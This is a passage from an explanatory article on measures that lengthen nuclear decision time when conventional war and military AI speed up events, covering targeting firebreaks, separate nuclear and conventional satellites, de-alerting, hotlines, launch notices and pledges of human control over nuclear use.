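Kimball proposes something similar for armed forces, in the form of technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop command software from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. One simple firebreak would be a list of radars, satellites and bases that targeting software could not propose as targets without a senior officer's approval. The list would do little to slow an army's other operations, but such lists can be years out of date, as the error at Minab showed.

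### Loosening the links

Some measures weaken a fast activity's connection to other systems without slowing the activity. Under South Korea's "sidecar" rule, when share futures rise or fall 5 per cent and stay there for a minute, computer programs may not send orders in the same direction to the main share market for five minutes. Ordinary orders and futures trading continue.

Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counts 72 uses of the sidecar across two markets by the end of July 2026. On two consecutive days that week, the sidecar took effect but prices kept falling until the whole market halted. Critics say traders rush to place orders before the threshold is reached and that more orders build up during the pause. The United States dropped its version in 1999.

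States can end the entanglement of nuclear and conventional missions by giving each its own equipment. American protected communications satellites now carry both nuclear orders and battlefield messages, and the Space Force is developing separate successors for the two jobs. An opponent could then jam the battlefield satellites without appearing to attack nuclear command. The main objection is that shared satellites may deter attacks because attacking them is so dangerous, so separation could make war in space more likely while making nuclear war less likely. Separation is also expensive, and new satellites take many years to build.

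Conventional and nuclear forces are easier to keep separate before they have been combined. In 2006 the Bush administration asked Congress for money to put conventional warheads on some submarine-launched Trident missiles, which otherwise carry nuclear warheads. Congress refused, largely because Russian officers watching a launch could not have told which type of warhead was coming.

Governments could instead promise not to attack each other's NC3, including by hacking. Two agreements are partial precedents. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about signs of interference with their warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. The 1988 agreement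 does not cover command posts.

A promise about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be harder to keep, because spying on a command network takes much the same access as disabling it, and warning satellites that also serve missile defence are tempting targets in a conventional war. A promise between the largest powers would also not bind other states such as Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons but hit Russia's warning radar at Armavir.

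Banks, pension funds and power companies can loosen their own links to fast-moving systems without anyone else's consent. After the gilt crisis of 2022, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended that liability-driven funds hold enough spare collateral to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. This buffer gives pension trustees the days they need to send the funds more money. In 2025 long-dated gilt yields rose above their 2022 peak without a similar spiral of forced gilt sales, although the rise was much slower than in 2022.

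Manual controls have also proved useful. On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine by taking over the grid operators' computers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored supplies within about six hours. A company that had removed its manual switches, or dismissed the people who knew how to use them, could not have restored power this way. Keeping the switches and trained staff costs money every year, but they are rarely needed, so managers under pressure to save tend to cut them.

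### Moving the deadline

Changing the deadline itself would add the most time to a nuclear decision. A government that gave up launch on warning could wait for the first explosions, or for proof that there were none. This would help whatever made the warning hard to interpret, including a fast conventional war.

Defenders of launch on warning reply that it complicates an attacker's plans. The United States keeps 400 missiles in silos, and an opponent who knew they would stay there under attack could count on destroying most of them. A president who waited might also be killed, or lose contact with the forces. These arguments are stronger for Russia than for the United States, whose submarines could still do immense damage. Russia relies more on land-based missiles and usually keeps fewer submarines at sea. A promise to wait also cannot be verified, so it might not reassure anyone.

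Lowering alert levels can involve physical changes, which are easier to see. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 land-based missiles off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced eight days later that he would do the same with 503 Soviet missiles. There was no sign that deterrence suffered, but relations between the two countries were then better than at any time since 1945.

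The standard objection to lowering alert levels is that countries might race to raise them again when relations get worse. Suppose both countries need 24 hours to make their missiles ready again, and each would take six hours to notice that the other had started. A government that started first would have usable missiles for six hours while its opponent had none. Each might therefore rush to start, which the other would see as preparation for war. This six-hour lead matters little if both have missile submarines at sea, so lower alert levels are much safer for countries with such submarines. Even then, governments would probably raise alert levels at the start of a serious conventional war, which is when indirect risk is greatest.

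Survivable forces make both reforms easier to accept, but they have not been enough to bring them about. The United States and Russia have had submarines at sea for more than sixty years without giving up launch on warning. China long stored its warheads apart from its launchers, but is now building silos and moving towards launch on warning. SIPRI thinks this is probably partly because China worries that advanced American conventional weapons, which are becoming more autonomous, could threaten its deterrent. If so, conventional weapons have already helped shorten the time available for a nuclear decision by encouraging a change in posture during peacetime.

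A smaller step would be for Russia and the United States to keep their missile submarines away from each other's coasts. In Barrett's fault tree, this change cut the estimated risk by two-thirds. But submarines survive by hiding, so neither side could easily check the other's compliance without making both fleets more vulnerable.

### Hotlines and notices

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took almost 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. The American and Soviet governments set up a direct link the following year. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israel attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft took off to help it. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why.

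This is close to the situation that worries theorists, in which one nuclear power sees sudden military activity by another during a fast war between other countries. The message was useful because Soviet officers could check it by watching the planes. A simple denial would be less useful, because a government that was attacking would also issue one.

Hotlines fail mostly because someone decides not to use them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. Chinese officials tend to see such lines as something to withhold when they are angry, and worry that the lines encourage American forces to take risks close to China.

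India and Pakistan have a military hotline, which they used to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. But India did not use it on 9 March 2022, when it accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and it admitted the error two days later. The missile was unarmed and Pakistan did not retaliate. During the fighting in May 2025, Pakistani officers would have had far less reason to think that a lone missile was a mistake.

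Governments can also send notices in advance, which uses none of the time available for a decision. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. India and Pakistan have had a similar agreement since 2005, but it covers only ballistic missile tests. A notice must also reach the radar operators, and Norway's notice of a 1995 rocket launch did not reach Russia's.

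One way to lengthen decision time is to put the two sides' officers in the same room. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers worked together in Colorado in case the change of date disrupted their missile-warning computers. During that time, Russia fired short-range missiles at Chechnya, and American satellites detected them. The Russian officers in the room could help to explain the launches. In 2000 the two countries agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing missile-warning data, but it never opened.

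*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In that agreement, the American and Soviet navies settled rules for ships operating close together, signals to explain what they were doing, and yearly meetings to discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common afterwards. A version for autonomous weapons would need a way to tell an opponent that a drone had malfunctioned, and a reason for the opponent to believe it. The 1972 agreement covered ships whose officers could see each other and shared an interest in staying alive.

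### What promises of human control leave out

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have stated that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The best-known statement came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in Lima. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a step, call it valuable but only a first step.

The promise that a person will decide does not determine how much time that person has or how good the information is. People approved the strike on the school in Minab, and people made every choice in Weiner and Kütt's simulation. SIPRI similarly argues that AI outside nuclear systems affects the conditions that human judgment needs.

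The promise rules out automated launch, a bad response to time pressure that some teams planned in Schneider's wargame. However, the fear behind those plans would remain, and a state that kept the promise might instead decide to fire earlier or let field commanders launch on their own authority.

Requiring more human approvals also has a drawback, because each one takes time. SIPRI suggests requiring several layers of authorisation before any nuclear use, which would guard against one person's mistake. Under a 30-minute deadline, two more approvals of three minutes each would reduce a 13-minute decision window to seven minutes. The extra layers fit much better with a policy of waiting out an attack, because the decision would no longer have to be made within minutes.

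Other proposals cover more than the launch decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review and approval rules that tighten as risk rises, both for military decision support in general and for "nuclear-adjacent systems." If governments read that term broadly, it could include targeting software in a conventional war. For nuclear systems, Agahi describes work on programs that would spot false missile tracks or faulty sensors.

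### Where the talks stand

Formal limits on nuclear weapons have weakened while this discussion has grown. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. In the same week, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration on its responsible use, but the United States and China did not. A few months earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which the United States and Russia voted against.

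In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts meeting in Rome urged governments to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, wrote in September that the principle of human control over nuclear launches was still the best result diplomacy had produced. The states concerned had not agreed on definitions or a way to hold each other to the principle, and had not held sustained discussions on how to apply it. Kimball wants them to make the commitment formal, move away from prompt retaliation and declare that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

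Only one of these proposals, the move away from prompt retaliation, would directly give a leader more minutes to decide. SIPRI lists hotlines and notification rules among the measures that governments could adapt to AI in conventional war, but it offers them as subjects for further work. It recommends starting with detailed scenarios that show officials from nuclear-armed states where a targeting program or an autonomous weapon might affect a nuclear decision, before negotiations begin.
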